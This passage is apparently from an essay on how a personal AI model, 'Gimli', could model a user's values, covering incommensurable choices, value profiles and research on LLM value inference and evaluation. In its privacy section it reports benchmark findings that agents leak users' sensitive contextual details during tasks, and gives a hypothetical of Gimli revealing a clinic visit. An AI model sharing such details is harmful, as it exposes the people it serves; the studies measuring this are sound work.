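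The *untrustworthiness problem* concerns how we would feel about a machine that never finds a decision hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. Wang suggests that if the student had found this easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and that we may likewise hesitate to give such a machine important decisions. This is a thought experiment rather than evidence about users, and Wang admits that we have long let ordinary software choose for us without expecting it to find choices hard. People probably don't want a route planner to struggle over its choices, but they might reasonably want an assistant that handles their medical secrets to recognise when it should stop.

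The *unreliability problem* is the most convincing of the three, because it affects everything an assistant learns from choices. Suppose Wang books a trip to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. He may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. A system that has only the booking to go on can't distinguish these cases, and may record a preference that never existed.

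Suppose Frank gives privacy and pleasure equal weight and has a consistency parameter β of 5, as in the earlier example of a logistic choice model. He then picks A over B half the time, and A+ over B about 53 per cent of the time. If he had no preference and picked on a whim, he would choose A+ over B 50 per cent of the time. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take roughly 2,000 answers.

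Asking users is more efficient than watching what they do. Wang doubts that surveys could offer "incommensurable" as an answer, because few people can distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty. The small-improvement test partly avoids this difficulty, since Frank can answer "A+", "B" or "neither" without knowing the concept. His answers can rule out that A and B are exactly equal, but not that he doesn't know which is better.

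### A range of weights

Wang suggests using an *ensemble*, a group of models that score the same options. He takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person in this position to a jury whose members disagree. In Wang's version, each model computes a weighted sum, with weights that differ slightly from model to model. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it highest, and otherwise the choice is hard.

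Suppose Frank considers any weight on privacy from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable, and pleasure gets the rest:

| | Privacy 0.3, pleasure 0.7 | Both 0.5 | Privacy 0.7, pleasure 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close friends | 0.41 | 0.55 | **0.69** |
| B: whole school | **0.65** | 0.55 | 0.45 |

B leads when privacy has a weight of 0.3 and A leads when it has a weight of 0.7, so the range of weights doesn't settle which is better. A+ scores 0.445 at 0.3 and 0.705 at 0.7. It beats A at every weight in the range but still loses to B at 0.3. This is the pattern in the small-improvement test, which no single weight can produce. If A's pleasure score rose above about 0.54, A would beat B at every weight in the range, and Gimli could choose it.

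Whether this answers Wang depends on what the range represents. The table would be the same if Frank had an exact weight, such as 0.62, and Gimli had only narrowed it down to between 0.3 and 0.7. Wang anticipates this ambiguity. He says robust optimisation uses continuous ranges to represent uncertainty about a correct weight, whereas his ensemble contains separate, exact sets of weights, none of which is uniquely correct.

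A continuous range of weights and a set of separate weights give the same result here. A's lead over B is 1.2 times the weight on privacy, minus 0.6, which changes steadily across the range. If A wins at both ends, it wins everywhere in between, so two jurors at 0.3 and 0.7 reach the same verdict as infinitely many. Robust optimisation and Wang's agent do use the range differently. Robust optimisation typically chooses the option with the best worst-case score, which is B, because its lowest score is 0.45 and A's is 0.41. Wang's agent would report that the choice is hard.

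The ensemble can therefore behave as Wang wants, but its weights alone don't show that the options are incommensurable. The evidence for that has to come from how the designer obtained the range. If further answers from Frank keep narrowing the range, it reflected Gimli's uncertainty, and Gimli should continue asking, within reason. If Frank has thought about it and says that any weight in the range would suit him, the range describes his values, and Gimli should not try to narrow it. A designer could store Gimli's uncertainty separately from the range Frank accepts, because Gimli may also be unsure where that range begins and ends.

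Wang doesn't discuss another weakness of the ensemble. He says that the jurors all report equality when two options are identical, but with two values that is the only time they can. Two different options can tie at no more than one weight, as A and B do at 0.5. The ensemble therefore can't represent someone who is indifferent between two different options, and it treats trivial differences as hard choices. If one setting were better than another by 0.001 on privacy and worse by 0.001 on pleasure, the jurors would disagree and Gimli might interrupt Frank's dinner to ask about it. The designer needs a second rule that ignores disagreements when very little is at stake.

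### Swapping into a worse position

If an AI system has no preference between some options, a series of switches can leave the user with a worse option than he started with. A fixed weight avoids this risk. Suppose Frank's account is set to A+. The app offers B, and since neither is better, Gimli is free to switch and does. A month later, the app offers plain A. Neither A nor B is better, so Gimli switches again. Frank now has A, though he could have kept A+, which is better at every weight. With a fixed weight of 0.5, Gimli would have kept A+, because A+ scores 0.575 and B scores 0.55.

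In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a musician switches to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and finally pays to return to her original career. She now has the same career but less money, and could repeat the cycle.

One of several replies the encyclopedia reports is that a career needs commitment, so constant switching defeats the purpose of either choice. This works less well for a privacy setting, which Frank can change in a second. Broome's reply applies more widely. If you choose law over music, you have also decided against any worse career in music, so if someone offers you such a career, you should stick with law. You may change your mind, provided that you disown the earlier choice, because it makes no sense to endorse both decisions at once.

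An assistant can prevent this loss without inventing a weight if it remembers every option the user has given up and refuses any option worse than one of them. When the app offers A, Gimli sees that Frank gave up A+, which is better than A, and stays with B. Gimli could still go back to A+.

The rule makes Gimli's choices depend on history, so two users with the same values and options may get different settings. It can also trap people. If the app stops offering A+ and Frank comes to hate being visible to his whole school, Gimli would keep refusing A because of an option that no longer exists. Following Broome, Gimli should clear its record when Frank says he has changed his mind, and also remove options from it that are no longer available.

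Jurors can disagree about each possible outcome of a gamble and still all favour taking it. Suppose a coin toss would change Frank's current setting. Heads would raise privacy by 0.4 and lower pleasure by 0.3, and tails would raise pleasure by 0.4 and lower privacy by 0.3. The jurors at 0.3 and 0.7 disagree about whether heads would be an improvement, and about tails too. But on average the toss raises both scores by 0.05, so every juror favours tossing. Gimli would therefore gamble, even though it couldn't say that Frank was better off whichever way the coin landed. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a similar case with apples and oranges. It proves that, given enough variety in the options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both a ban on such gambles and the independence axiom, a standard principle of decision theory. A careful designer would not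 let Gimli gamble with Frank's settings based on averages alone.

### Whether the system should settle the matter itself

Wang argues that an agent which recognised a hard choice would still face a *Resolution Problem*. By his definition, an agent resolves such a choice when it forms a preference by deliberating, having had none before. Sartre's student might decide that he is above all a son, or above all a patriot, and would become a somewhat different person by doing so. Tossing a coin would give him a decision without resolving the choice in this sense. Wang says no known technology lets AI agents revise their own objectives in this way. Some systems can modify the rewards they pursue, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

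He leaves open whether we should want such agents, and warns that an agent that can revise its objectives may drift away from ours and make decisions that are harder to explain. A more basic objection for a personal assistant is that Gimli's weights are supposed to describe Frank. If Gimli came on reflection to care more about privacy, that would not be Frank's preference. So the Resolution Problem is a reason to let Frank do the resolving when a choice is important enough to need it, rather than a reason to make Gimli more autonomous.

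Gimli must still act in the meantime. Spizzirri (2026) argues more generally in *The Specification Trap* that keeping several undominated options only postpones the trade-off. When the system acts, it has to use a hidden weight, break the tie arbitrarily or rely on human judgement.

### Pick, follow a default, keep the choice open or ask

Eckersley lists several things a system can do when it can't rank its options, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching harder for a better option. He considers none of them ideal. Searching is a sensible start because it can find an option that removes the need to rank the others. If Gimli could show the whole school only which district Frank is in, and this scored 0.8 on privacy and 0.7 on pleasure, it would beat both A and B at every weight.

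If the search fails and the choice is minor, Gimli can pick either option. Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as all the others from choosing one that is not worse than any other. When two options are incommensurable, only the second is possible. Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Chang would still find something wrong with it, but few users would want an assistant to raise the matter. Once Gimli has picked, it should keep to its choice, or it will start swapping one option for the other.

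Picking is much worse for a grave choice. Suppose Frank is seriously ill and has to decide whether to tell his relatives, who would help him but would also never leave him alone. A University of Oxford article that applies Chang's ideas to medical decisions argues that people in such cases should deliberate and commit themselves rather than leave the choice to chance, because this acknowledges how much the values at stake matter. That seems right even if Chang is wrong about parity, because Frank will have to live with the decision and explain it to his family, and a random choice made by his phone would be a very poor explanation.

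A default suits minor, recurring choices. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a rule from the economist Truman Bewley, under which an agent leaves its default only for an option it prefers. Gimli would keep Frank's current setting until another one beat it at every weight. This prevents the swaps described above and rarely bothers him. But it gives great power to whoever sets the default, because Frank keeps whichever of A or B he starts with, although his values are the same in both cases. A default is acceptable for a grave choice only if Frank chose it himself beforehand, for example by telling Gimli whom to contact if he is unconscious.

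Gimli can also take the option that is easiest to undo, as it did by holding Frank's late-night posts until morning. In the case of his illness, that means telling his relatives nothing yet. This gives Frank time to think, which is useful when the choice is serious and waiting does little harm, but it is a bad response if he needs help tonight. The rule also favours silence, which is nearly always the reversible option in matters of privacy. An assistant that applied it to every small choice would in effect give privacy an enormous weight, and Frank would miss out on things he enjoys.

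The remaining option is to ask the user. Chang thinks machines in general should stop and wait for a human whenever they meet a hard choice. Wang replies that this would defeat the purpose of systems that must decide constantly or within seconds. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous. But Gimli should ask Frank about grave choices, since they are rare and most can wait an hour, and handle the trivial ones itself. When a choice also exposes Harold, Frank's answer isn't enough. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that hard choices become political once several people with different interests and unequal power have a stake in them.

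Frank has already said that he can't state an exchange rate, so asking him for one again is useless. Gimli should instead describe concretely what Frank would gain and lose under each option, without recommending one. After Frank answers, Gimli should ask whether he now prefers that option or just wanted to finish deciding. If he now prefers B to A, Gimli can remove all weights on privacy above 0.5 from Frank's range. If he only wanted to finish deciding, Gimli should carry out his choice and leave the range unchanged.

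## Language-model assistants that infer and apply a user's values

A language model can discuss such choices with Frank in ordinary English and store his answers as sentences instead of weights. If Gimli ran on one, its record of Frank might begin "Enjoys being seen, but wants to decide for himself who sees him". Frank could read that and say whether it was right, but checking whether the model acts on it is harder.

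### Where an assistant keeps the profile

The simplest place to put a written profile is in the assistant's instructions, the text the model reads before each request. Frank could write the profile himself, or Gimli could draft it from his answers. When he asks Gimli to post a photo, the model reads his request together with a line such as "privacy matters more to Frank than recognition, except at competitions".

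An assistant with memory builds its own record from past chats. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish memory, the facts a system extracts from a user's messages, from inference, the conclusions it draws beyond them. In their example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help her write an email requesting sick leave. The model can store the request in memory and can also infer something about her health and how she gets on with her manager, though she has mentioned neither.

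A profile can also guide a *reward model*, which scores answers by how well they suit people. Developers mainly use these scores to train language models, but an assistant could use them to choose among its drafts. A reward model trained on many people's ratings tends to favour what the average rater liked. If it is given Frank's profile along with three possible captions, it can estimate how well each caption suits Frank rather than the average rater.

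These methods differ from numerical weights in how exact they are and how easily someone can correct or check them:

| | Precision | Correction by the user | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical weights | Fix an exact exchange rate | Change a number, with predictable effects on every total | Recalculate the decision |
| Written description | Can state exceptions, but "matters more" fixes no rate | Edit a sentence, with less predictable effects | Read it, then test whether decisions change when it does |
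| Memory from chats | Depends on what the user happened to mention | Delete an entry, though the system may infer it again | Trace each entry to its source messages, if the system keeps the links |
| Reward model with a profile | Gives each draft a number, but usually none for each value | Edit the profile | Compare scores with and without a given statement |

Words can express some priorities that weights can't. No fixed weights could make Gimli publicise Frank's bronze medal but share the joke about winning gold only with friends. The sentence "wants recognition only for things he has really done" covers both cases, but Gimli can't tell from it how much privacy Frank would give up for recognition. A designer could use weights for routine trade-offs and sentences for exceptions, as long as the system has a rule for which takes precedence.

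### How well written profiles predict judgements

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a short written profile reveals about a person's judgements. One language model, the *encoder*, used some of the person's ratings to write a profile of the values that might explain them, in phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". Another model, the *decoder*, used the profile to predict the same person's ratings of other items. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

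They used six datasets covering political opinions in the United States and Britain, hate speech, toxic language, moral judgements and preferences between chatbot answers. For comparison, they trained some decoders with no information about the person, others with the person's demographic details, and others with the person's original ratings.

The original ratings gave the best predictions on the four larger datasets, followed by the profiles written by the strongest encoder. Profiles gave better predictions than demographic details in every dataset that included such details except the American opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

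Sorensen and colleagues report that the profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the usable information in the ratings. This figure compares how much the profiles and the ratings each reduced the decoder's error, and is not the share of answers predicted correctly. The error is higher when the decoder gives less probability to the person's actual answer. Suppose the average error is 1.00 when the decoder has no information about the person, 0.90 when it has their ratings and 0.93 when it has their profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.10 and the profile by 0.07, so the profile keeps 70 per cent of the information, even though neither helps very much. In the moral dataset, the researchers treated each value, right or duty, rather than each person, as a separate "rater".

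The main reason to accept some loss of accuracy is that Frank can read and edit a profile. That is useful only if the decoder responds to the words as he would expect. To check this, the researchers took pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions for the same question, and asked another language model to match each profile to its prediction. For the question of whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, for example, one profile put the collective good first and the other put individual liberty first. The model matched 80 to 96 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Large edits to a profile should therefore have sensible effects. The test doesn't show what happens if Frank changes "strongly values privacy" to "somewhat values privacy", which is the kind of edit he would make most often.

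The decoders also estimated their own accuracy reliably. When they gave an answer a probability of 80 per cent, it was right about 80 per cent of the time. An assistant with this property could act when it was confident and otherwise ask Frank. But these decoders were trained for the task, so a designer shouldn't assume that an ordinary chatbot's stated confidence is as reliable.

Sorensen and colleagues didn't compare profiles against numerical weights, and most of their raters judged statements or pieces of text. Their results are good evidence that a paragraph can capture how people differ in such judgements, but they don't show that a paragraph could predict when Frank would trade privacy for company.

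### Finding the relevant part of a long profile

Most of a profile that covers all of Frank's life will be irrelevant to any one decision. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) measured how well reward models predict a user's preferences from such a profile. Its 288 imaginary users each had about 200 statements of opinion, based on a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, and four statements about style, such as a preference for warm or concise writing. Six models read a profile and a question, then chose which of two answers the user would prefer.

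The best model chose correctly 42 per cent of the time without a profile and about 75 per cent with the full one. When the researchers supplied only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent, partly because they had kept only the questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under that condition. Even so, the gap suggests that the models could apply a relevant statement but often failed to find it among 200 others or give it enough weight. Gimli would probably do better if it first selected the few lines of Frank's profile that concern location and company, and decided from those.

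The models also tended to put style ahead of values. In some pairs, one answer fitted the user's values but not their preferred style, and the other did the reverse. When the profile didn't say which mattered more, the models favoured the answer with the right style by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favoured it when the profile contained only four statements about values and four about style, so a long profile wasn't the cause. For Frank, who likes chatty messages, such a model might choose a warm caption that names his hotel over a dull one that doesn't. The designer can reduce this risk by stating in the profile that values come before style, which improved accuracy in the study.

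### What people reveal in conversation

Few people will write 200 statements about themselves. An assistant could instead infer the profile from ordinary chats, but many chats reveal little about the user's values. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed conversations from one week in February 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. From a random sample of 700,000, they kept the 308,210 that called for some subjective judgement. In 54.9 per cent of these, they found no value expressed by the user.

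To protect users' privacy, the researchers counted only values that people stated explicitly. If someone choosing between a resort and a campsite said they wanted a reunion to strengthen family bonds, the researchers counted family bonds as a value. If the person also mentioned the cost, the researchers didn't infer a concern for poorer relatives. So the figure shows that people often don't state their values, but their chats may still contain clues to them.

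The values people did state are also of limited help to Gimli. The most common were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, and several others in the top ten describe how a piece of work should turn out. A request from Frank for a clear summary of his chemistry notes gives Gimli no evidence about whether he wants his classmates to know where he is.

An assistant that infers unstated values faces the identification problem again, because different priorities can produce the same request. Frank might ask for help declining a party because he wants solitude, has no money or dislikes the host. Timing also matters, because a chat can temporarily shift the priorities the assistant is trying to record.

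The assistant can reduce the guesswork by asking questions. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested how well models do this. In one task, a simulated user had a question and up to three preferences, which they would reveal only if asked a relevant question. The assistant could ask ten questions, one at a time. After each reply, it drafted an answer to the user's original question, and a judge checked whether the draft satisfied every preference.

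One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine and type of restaurant, then about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about regional dishes and festivals before asking about dietary restrictions in its fifth. Success ranged from 32 to 98 per cent across all the tasks, which included the game of 20 Questions, and generally fell as the number of hidden preferences rose.

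The assistants in this test were small and are now old, so current models may well ask better questions. But the test was also easier than real life, because the simulated users answered truthfully and knew exactly what they wanted. The conversation ended as soon as a draft passed, so an assistant could succeed by luck, whereas Gimli has no judge to tell it when to stop asking. And avoiding spicy food is a limit, which is easier to discover than a rate of exchange.

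Users may find it easier to identify a value once an assistant has got something wrong. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to keep a diary of moments when a language model's response didn't fit the situation, and then to work out in groups which values had been at risk. The participants had mostly experienced these moments as surprising answers or failures in the task, not as ethical violations, but they could connect them to values such as research integrity. Text may also be a poor medium for correcting the model, because values are abstract and people often act on them without putting them into words. Participants imagined using maps and sliders instead, and some wanted the option of not using the model at all. The workshops didn't test these ideas.

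### When the model's priorities replace the user's

If Frank's profile doesn't cover a case, the model uses priorities it acquired in training. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured these defaults in *Knowing But Not Doing*, using 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, a model or a person chose among four actions, each of which served a different one of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers counted how often the chosen action served each value.

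The counts were almost identical for ten models from American and Chinese companies, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00. Between pairs of people, the correlations ran from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this difference is noise, because each of the 47 people answered only about 110 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000. But the average for people had a correlation of 0.99 with the average for models. The default therefore seems to suit the average American participant quite well and unusual people badly, and Frank couldn't avoid it by switching to another company's model.

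An instruction can greatly change these defaults. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models dilemmas that set two of Schwartz's values against each other, such as mass surveillance that would increase security but reduce self-direction. They then told two of the models to act as someone who puts one value above all others. The chosen value ranked first in all 20 cases, even when it was hedonism, which GPT-5.2 had ranked last without the instruction.

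But Frank has several moderate priorities rather than a single supreme value, and a profile like his is much harder to follow. The wording of a request can also shift the balance between values. When Zhang and colleagues described a dilemma as urgent and ruled out compromise, security became more prominent in all ten models' answers and hedonism became less prominent. A panicky message from Grace might therefore make Gimli more protective of Frank than his profile warrants.

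Models do much worse when they have to choose a specific action. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, showed ten models pictures of 8,707 household scenes and asked what a robot should do next. In one scene, the robot could mop up a slippery floor or comfort a woman crying nearby. By default, the models favoured safety and fitting in with people's routines and tended to pass over actions that protected privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default, the models chose the wrong action 80 per cent of the time. Scenes had an average of about seven possible actions, so if only one counted as correct, random guessing would have been wrong about 85 per cent of the time.

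Han and colleagues attribute the failures partly to models not recognising which action served the value, and partly to models having difficulty departing from the default. In a value model, failing to recognise the action is an error in the effect scores, and failing to depart from the default is an error in the priorities. Telling Gimli more firmly that Frank cares about privacy can correct only the error in the priorities.

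The two studies may also disagree because they set different tasks. Zhang and colleagues scored how strongly a written answer expressed a value, and a model can write like someone who loves privacy without being able to pick out the most private action. Models do better when the options are clearer. Huang, Qin and colleagues used actions written to represent distinct values, and four models picked the one that best fitted a named value 88.7 per cent of the time. The models did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held that value. Gimli's instructions should therefore tell the model to pick the option that best protects Frank's privacy, rather than to pretend to be Frank.

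A model's own account of its values is a poor guide to its defaults. In the Reddit study, the values models professed in Schwartz's questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices. People weren't much more consistent, at 0.41. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists several earlier studies that found similar gaps in models.

Asking a model to reason about values first doesn't reliably make its advice match the values it says the advice should encourage. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked models which values advice to a person should encourage, and then had them write the advice. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the chosen values and those in the advice, GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered immediately and 0.42 when it reasoned in steps first. Random labels scored about 0.30. Reasoning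 also lowered the scores of two small open models, but slightly raised the score of the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the disagreement may be measurement error, because the software's labels for the values in the advice didn't always match those of human readers.

Rakshit and colleagues got better results by checking and rewriting the finished advice than by correcting the reasoning. Gimli should likewise check each post against Frank's profile before publishing it, because a line in its reasoning about respecting his privacy doesn't show that the post respects it.

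Some defaults should override a user's profile. Claude strongly resisted what users wanted in 3.0 per cent of the conversations in Anthropic's study, usually when the request probably broke the company's rules. If Frank wanted to track a former girlfriend, Gimli should refuse to help, whatever is in Frank's profile. But a general leaning towards safety over pleasure should not override a profile in the way a rule against stalking does. A provider that wants to respect users' values should have few overriding rules and tell users what they are.

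### Keeping information private while completing a task

Many assistants can now read email, search files and send messages, so they regularly have to decide what information to share. Researchers test this by giving an agent access to more information than its task requires. In CI-Work, which *PrivacyFlow* describes, an agent in a simulated office has to tell a recipient the essential facts and withhold the sensitive ones. The tests score usefulness and privacy separately because an agent can avoid leaking information by doing nothing.

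*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that agents had high completion rates on tasks involving several tools, but that none consistently restricted information to those who needed it. The most useful agents were not the most private. Qwen3.6-plus, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash tended more towards high usefulness and weak privacy than Gemini 3.5 Flash did. An agent may also leak private details before its final message, by copying them into a search or a calendar entry, and a user who checked only that message would miss the leak.

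Much of the leaked information was unnecessary for the task, so these results don't show that the agents value usefulness above privacy. Suppose Frank asks Gimli to move his dinner with Harold to eight o'clock, and Gimli tells Harold that Frank will be late because he is at a clinic. Leaving out the clinic would have been just as useful and more private, so no positive weights on usefulness and privacy could justify mentioning it. Gimli missed a better option, and giving privacy a higher weight may not help. Gimli would face a trade-off if Harold were annoyed and only the true reason would placate him. Tests that include such cases would reveal more about an agent's priorities.

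*AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents were much better at guarding identifiers, such as credit card numbers, than contextual details, such as a person's preferences. In one of its examples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra violates contextual integrity while sending a job candidate an update from a human resources department. A card number looks sensitive wherever it appears, but whether a visit to a clinic is sensitive depends on who hears about it.

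These tests mostly cover single tasks. *PrivacyFlow* reports that no existing benchmark follows one agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment. The tests therefore leave out gradual exposure, which a personal assistant makes likely. For example, Harold could learn about the clinic from one message and the day of the appointment from another.

### The privacy of the profile itself

A value profile consists largely of preferences, which agents protect badly. It can also reveal more than the chats it came from. Frank's profile might summarise a dozen harmless requests as "Wants his mother to know less about his evenings", and he would be mortified if Gimli included that in a message to Grace.

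Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react to such conclusions. They built a tool that reads someone's exported ChatGPT history, infers things about the person and shows which messages each inference came from. For example, it might infer from a request to edit a note about sick leave that the user feels pressure to work while ill. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves.

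On average, participants reacted with more curiosity and interest than distress. Most still found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was accurate but they didn't want the system to know or use it. They were generally comfortable with the company behind the chatbot using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. This was true even of participants who said they worried a lot about privacy.

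These reactions may be milder than those of users in general. All 18 participants had agreed to let researchers analyse their chat histories, and people with more to hide might have declined. The participants also saw the inferences in a study rather than in an advertisement or an awkward message to a relative.

The two kinds of discomfort call for different controls. If Gimli wrongly infers that Frank is lonely, Frank needs a way to correct or delete the entry, and Gimli has to keep a record of the change or it will infer the same thing again from the same chats. If the entry is true, Frank may be happy for Gimli to use it when suggesting plans but not to pass it to a restaurant's booking system. He may also want to stop Gimli from inferring anything about some subjects, such as his health.

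A designer can also store less about each user. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people create their own profiles and choose what to expose. They also sorted raters into a few groups, each with one shared profile. On the American opinion survey and the toxicity ratings, eight shared profiles predicted people's answers about as well as individual profiles, but shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements. For some decisions, Frank could therefore pick the closest of eight ready-made descriptions, which would reveal much less about him than a profile drawn from his chats.

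If Gimli keeps a detailed profile, it should give the model only the lines that a task requires. To book a table, the model needs to be told that Frank likes quiet places, but not why he avoids his mother's neighbourhood. The results from Ghate and colleagues suggest that a shorter extract would also make Gimli's choices more accurate, so protecting Frank's privacy in this way wouldn't make Gimli less useful.

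## Testing the model against what people prefer

A shorter profile improves Gimli only if Gimli's posts come closer to what Frank wants, so someone has to compare the posts with what he wants. Researchers can make this kind of check in four ways: simulate users, test whether a model predicts choices that weren't used to build it, ask people whether they would accept its recommendations, or let it act and then ask people whether it did the right thing. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it, but the evidence is harder to collect.

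### Simulated users

Ajmeri and colleagues tested Elessar by simulation. They first asked 58 students who should see their location in situations that included a graduation ceremony, a hurricane and a visit to a bar with a fake ID. They then created 580 agents, ten for each student, and moved them between eight such places for 2,000 steps. The agents decided who could see where their users were, following one of four rules:

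| Rule | Average experience | Worst experience |
|---|---|---|
| Elessar | **1.305** | **−0.568** |
| Most common choice among those involved | 1.276 | −1.154 |
| Primary user's preference only | 1.226 | −1.138 |
| Most restrictive choice | 1.065 | −1.554 |

"Experience" is the utility a person gets from a decision. The last column gives the average of the lowest utility in each interaction. Elessar's rule raised the average by only 0.029 over majority choice, but it halved the worst loss. In a society where most users were relaxed about privacy, majority choice did very slightly better on average, though Elessar still did best on the worst case. Ajmeri and colleagues describe the differences as large, but they measure size relative to how much scores vary within the simulation, which doesn't show whether a person would notice.

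No student judged any of these decisions. The researchers set the utilities in advance, giving the most to each student's preferred policy and less to other policies the further they were from it. One student wanted to tell no one about being at a conference with co-workers. An agent that told only the student's companions still earned half the points for privacy, although the student might have found that as bad as telling everybody. The agents also chose posts using the same value preferences that the utilities were supposed to reflect. If the researchers had misread a student's preferences, the agent could have chosen the wrong post and still scored well.

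The experiment therefore tests Elessar's decision rule while assuming the rest of the model is right. Simulation suits this test because it can produce thousands of conflicts without exposing anyone. A designer could also use simulation to test the assumption by adding errors to the scores the agents use, judging the results by the original scores, and seeing how large the errors must be before Elessar loses its advantage.

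Sometimes the result of a simulation follows almost directly from its design. Mosca and Such ran ELVIRA on 500 conflicts in each of three portions of Facebook's network, and compared it with one system that maximised only utility and another that maximised only the promotion of values. Each of these two systems scored highest on the measure it maximised, and ELVIRA came between them on both. The friendships were real, but the software assigned people's value rankings and sharing preferences at random.

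Researchers now also use language models to play the users, but *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) reports that the simulated judge's verdict depended on which answer came first in 49 per cent of cases in one comparison. The figure rose to 73 per cent after the researchers paraphrased the description of the person it was playing, even though rewording a description doesn't change the person's preferences.

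### Predicting which promise people would keep

*Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) compared a value model with choices people made. In one of its scenarios, Paul wants to know when his eight-year-old daughter Mary reaches the park, because she is going there alone for the first time. In another, he has a meeting from three to five and doesn't want her updates. If Mary gets to the park at four, an app can't keep both agreements.

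The 396 participants were adults recruited online, and each played either a parent or an eight-year-old. They divided a pie chart among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility to show how much each value mattered to their character. They then wrote agreements for eight scenarios and used another pie chart to show how much each agreement supported the five values. When two agreements conflicted, they moved a slider towards the one they preferred. The agreements produced 1,067 conflicts.

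Participants preferred the newer agreement 65.5 per cent of the time, so an app that always followed it would be right in about two cases out of three. The researchers then gave statistical models more information:

| Information used | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Order of the agreements, and who the participant was | 68.4% |
| The same, plus values, using each person's own effect ratings | 72.3% |
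| The same, plus values, using everyone's average effect ratings | 74.4% |
| The same, plus values, using both kinds of effect rating | 75.1% |
| Order, participant, and whether each agreement required or forbade sharing | **77.6%** |
| Everything | **77.9%** |

Values clearly helped when the model had little other information. Knowing whether an agreement required or forbade something helped more, and an app can read that from the agreement without asking the user. When the model already had that information, adding values helped it match people's preferences in about three more of the 1,067 conflicts.

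Even those three may not reflect a real improvement. The paper describes no held-out data, so the researchers appear to have tested each model on the same conflicts they fitted it to. A model with ten extra numbers to adjust will usually match the data it was fitted to slightly better, even if those numbers measure nothing.

The comparison may understate what values contribute, however. An agreement that requires a child to share her location usually serves safety, and one that forbids it often serves privacy or independence, so the type of agreement may have carried much of the same information as the values.

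The formula may also have held the value model back. It measures how close an agreement's pie chart is to the user's, which is different from measuring how well the agreement serves the user's values. The paper's own numerical example shows the problem:

| | User's priorities | Agreement 1 | Agreement 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
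| Independence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Responsibility | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total distance from user** | | **0.4** | 0.6 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 0.21 | **0.23** |

Safety matters most to this user, and agreement 2 supports it far more. The formula still counts safety in favour of agreement 1, because agreement 1's score of 0.2 is closer to the user's 0.3 than agreement 2's 0.5 is. Adding up the distances favours agreement 1, while a weighted sum favours agreement 2. The study's modest results for values therefore apply to only one way of using them.

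Privacy, the value Gimli most needs to get right, had no significant effect in any of the models. Participants also rated it less consistently than any other value. Kayal and colleagues collected the general pie chart at the start and end of the session and calculated a reliability of 0.52 for privacy, against 0.75 for friendship. With two measurements, a reliability of 0.52 means the first and second ratings had a correlation of about 0.35. A rating that changes so much within one sitting would hide most of any effect privacy had, so we can't tell from the study whether privacy didn't matter to these choices or the pie chart measured it badly.

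Ratings of how agreements affect values looked much more reliable, at 0.91 to 0.99, but this kind of reliability rises with the number of raters. If about 200 people rated each scenario, a reliability of 0.97 is compatible with an average correlation of only 0.14 between two raters. High reliability here means that the group's average is dependable, even if individuals differ a good deal. That is enough for a designer who wants to use shared effect scores, and the average ratings predicted people's choices slightly better than their own ratings did.

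Kayal and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were playing roles. An adult imagining what an eight-year-old wants may rely on a stereotype, and real children may care more about independence. The newer agreement was always on the right of the slider, so participants may have preferred it partly because of its position.

### Predicting what an agent may share

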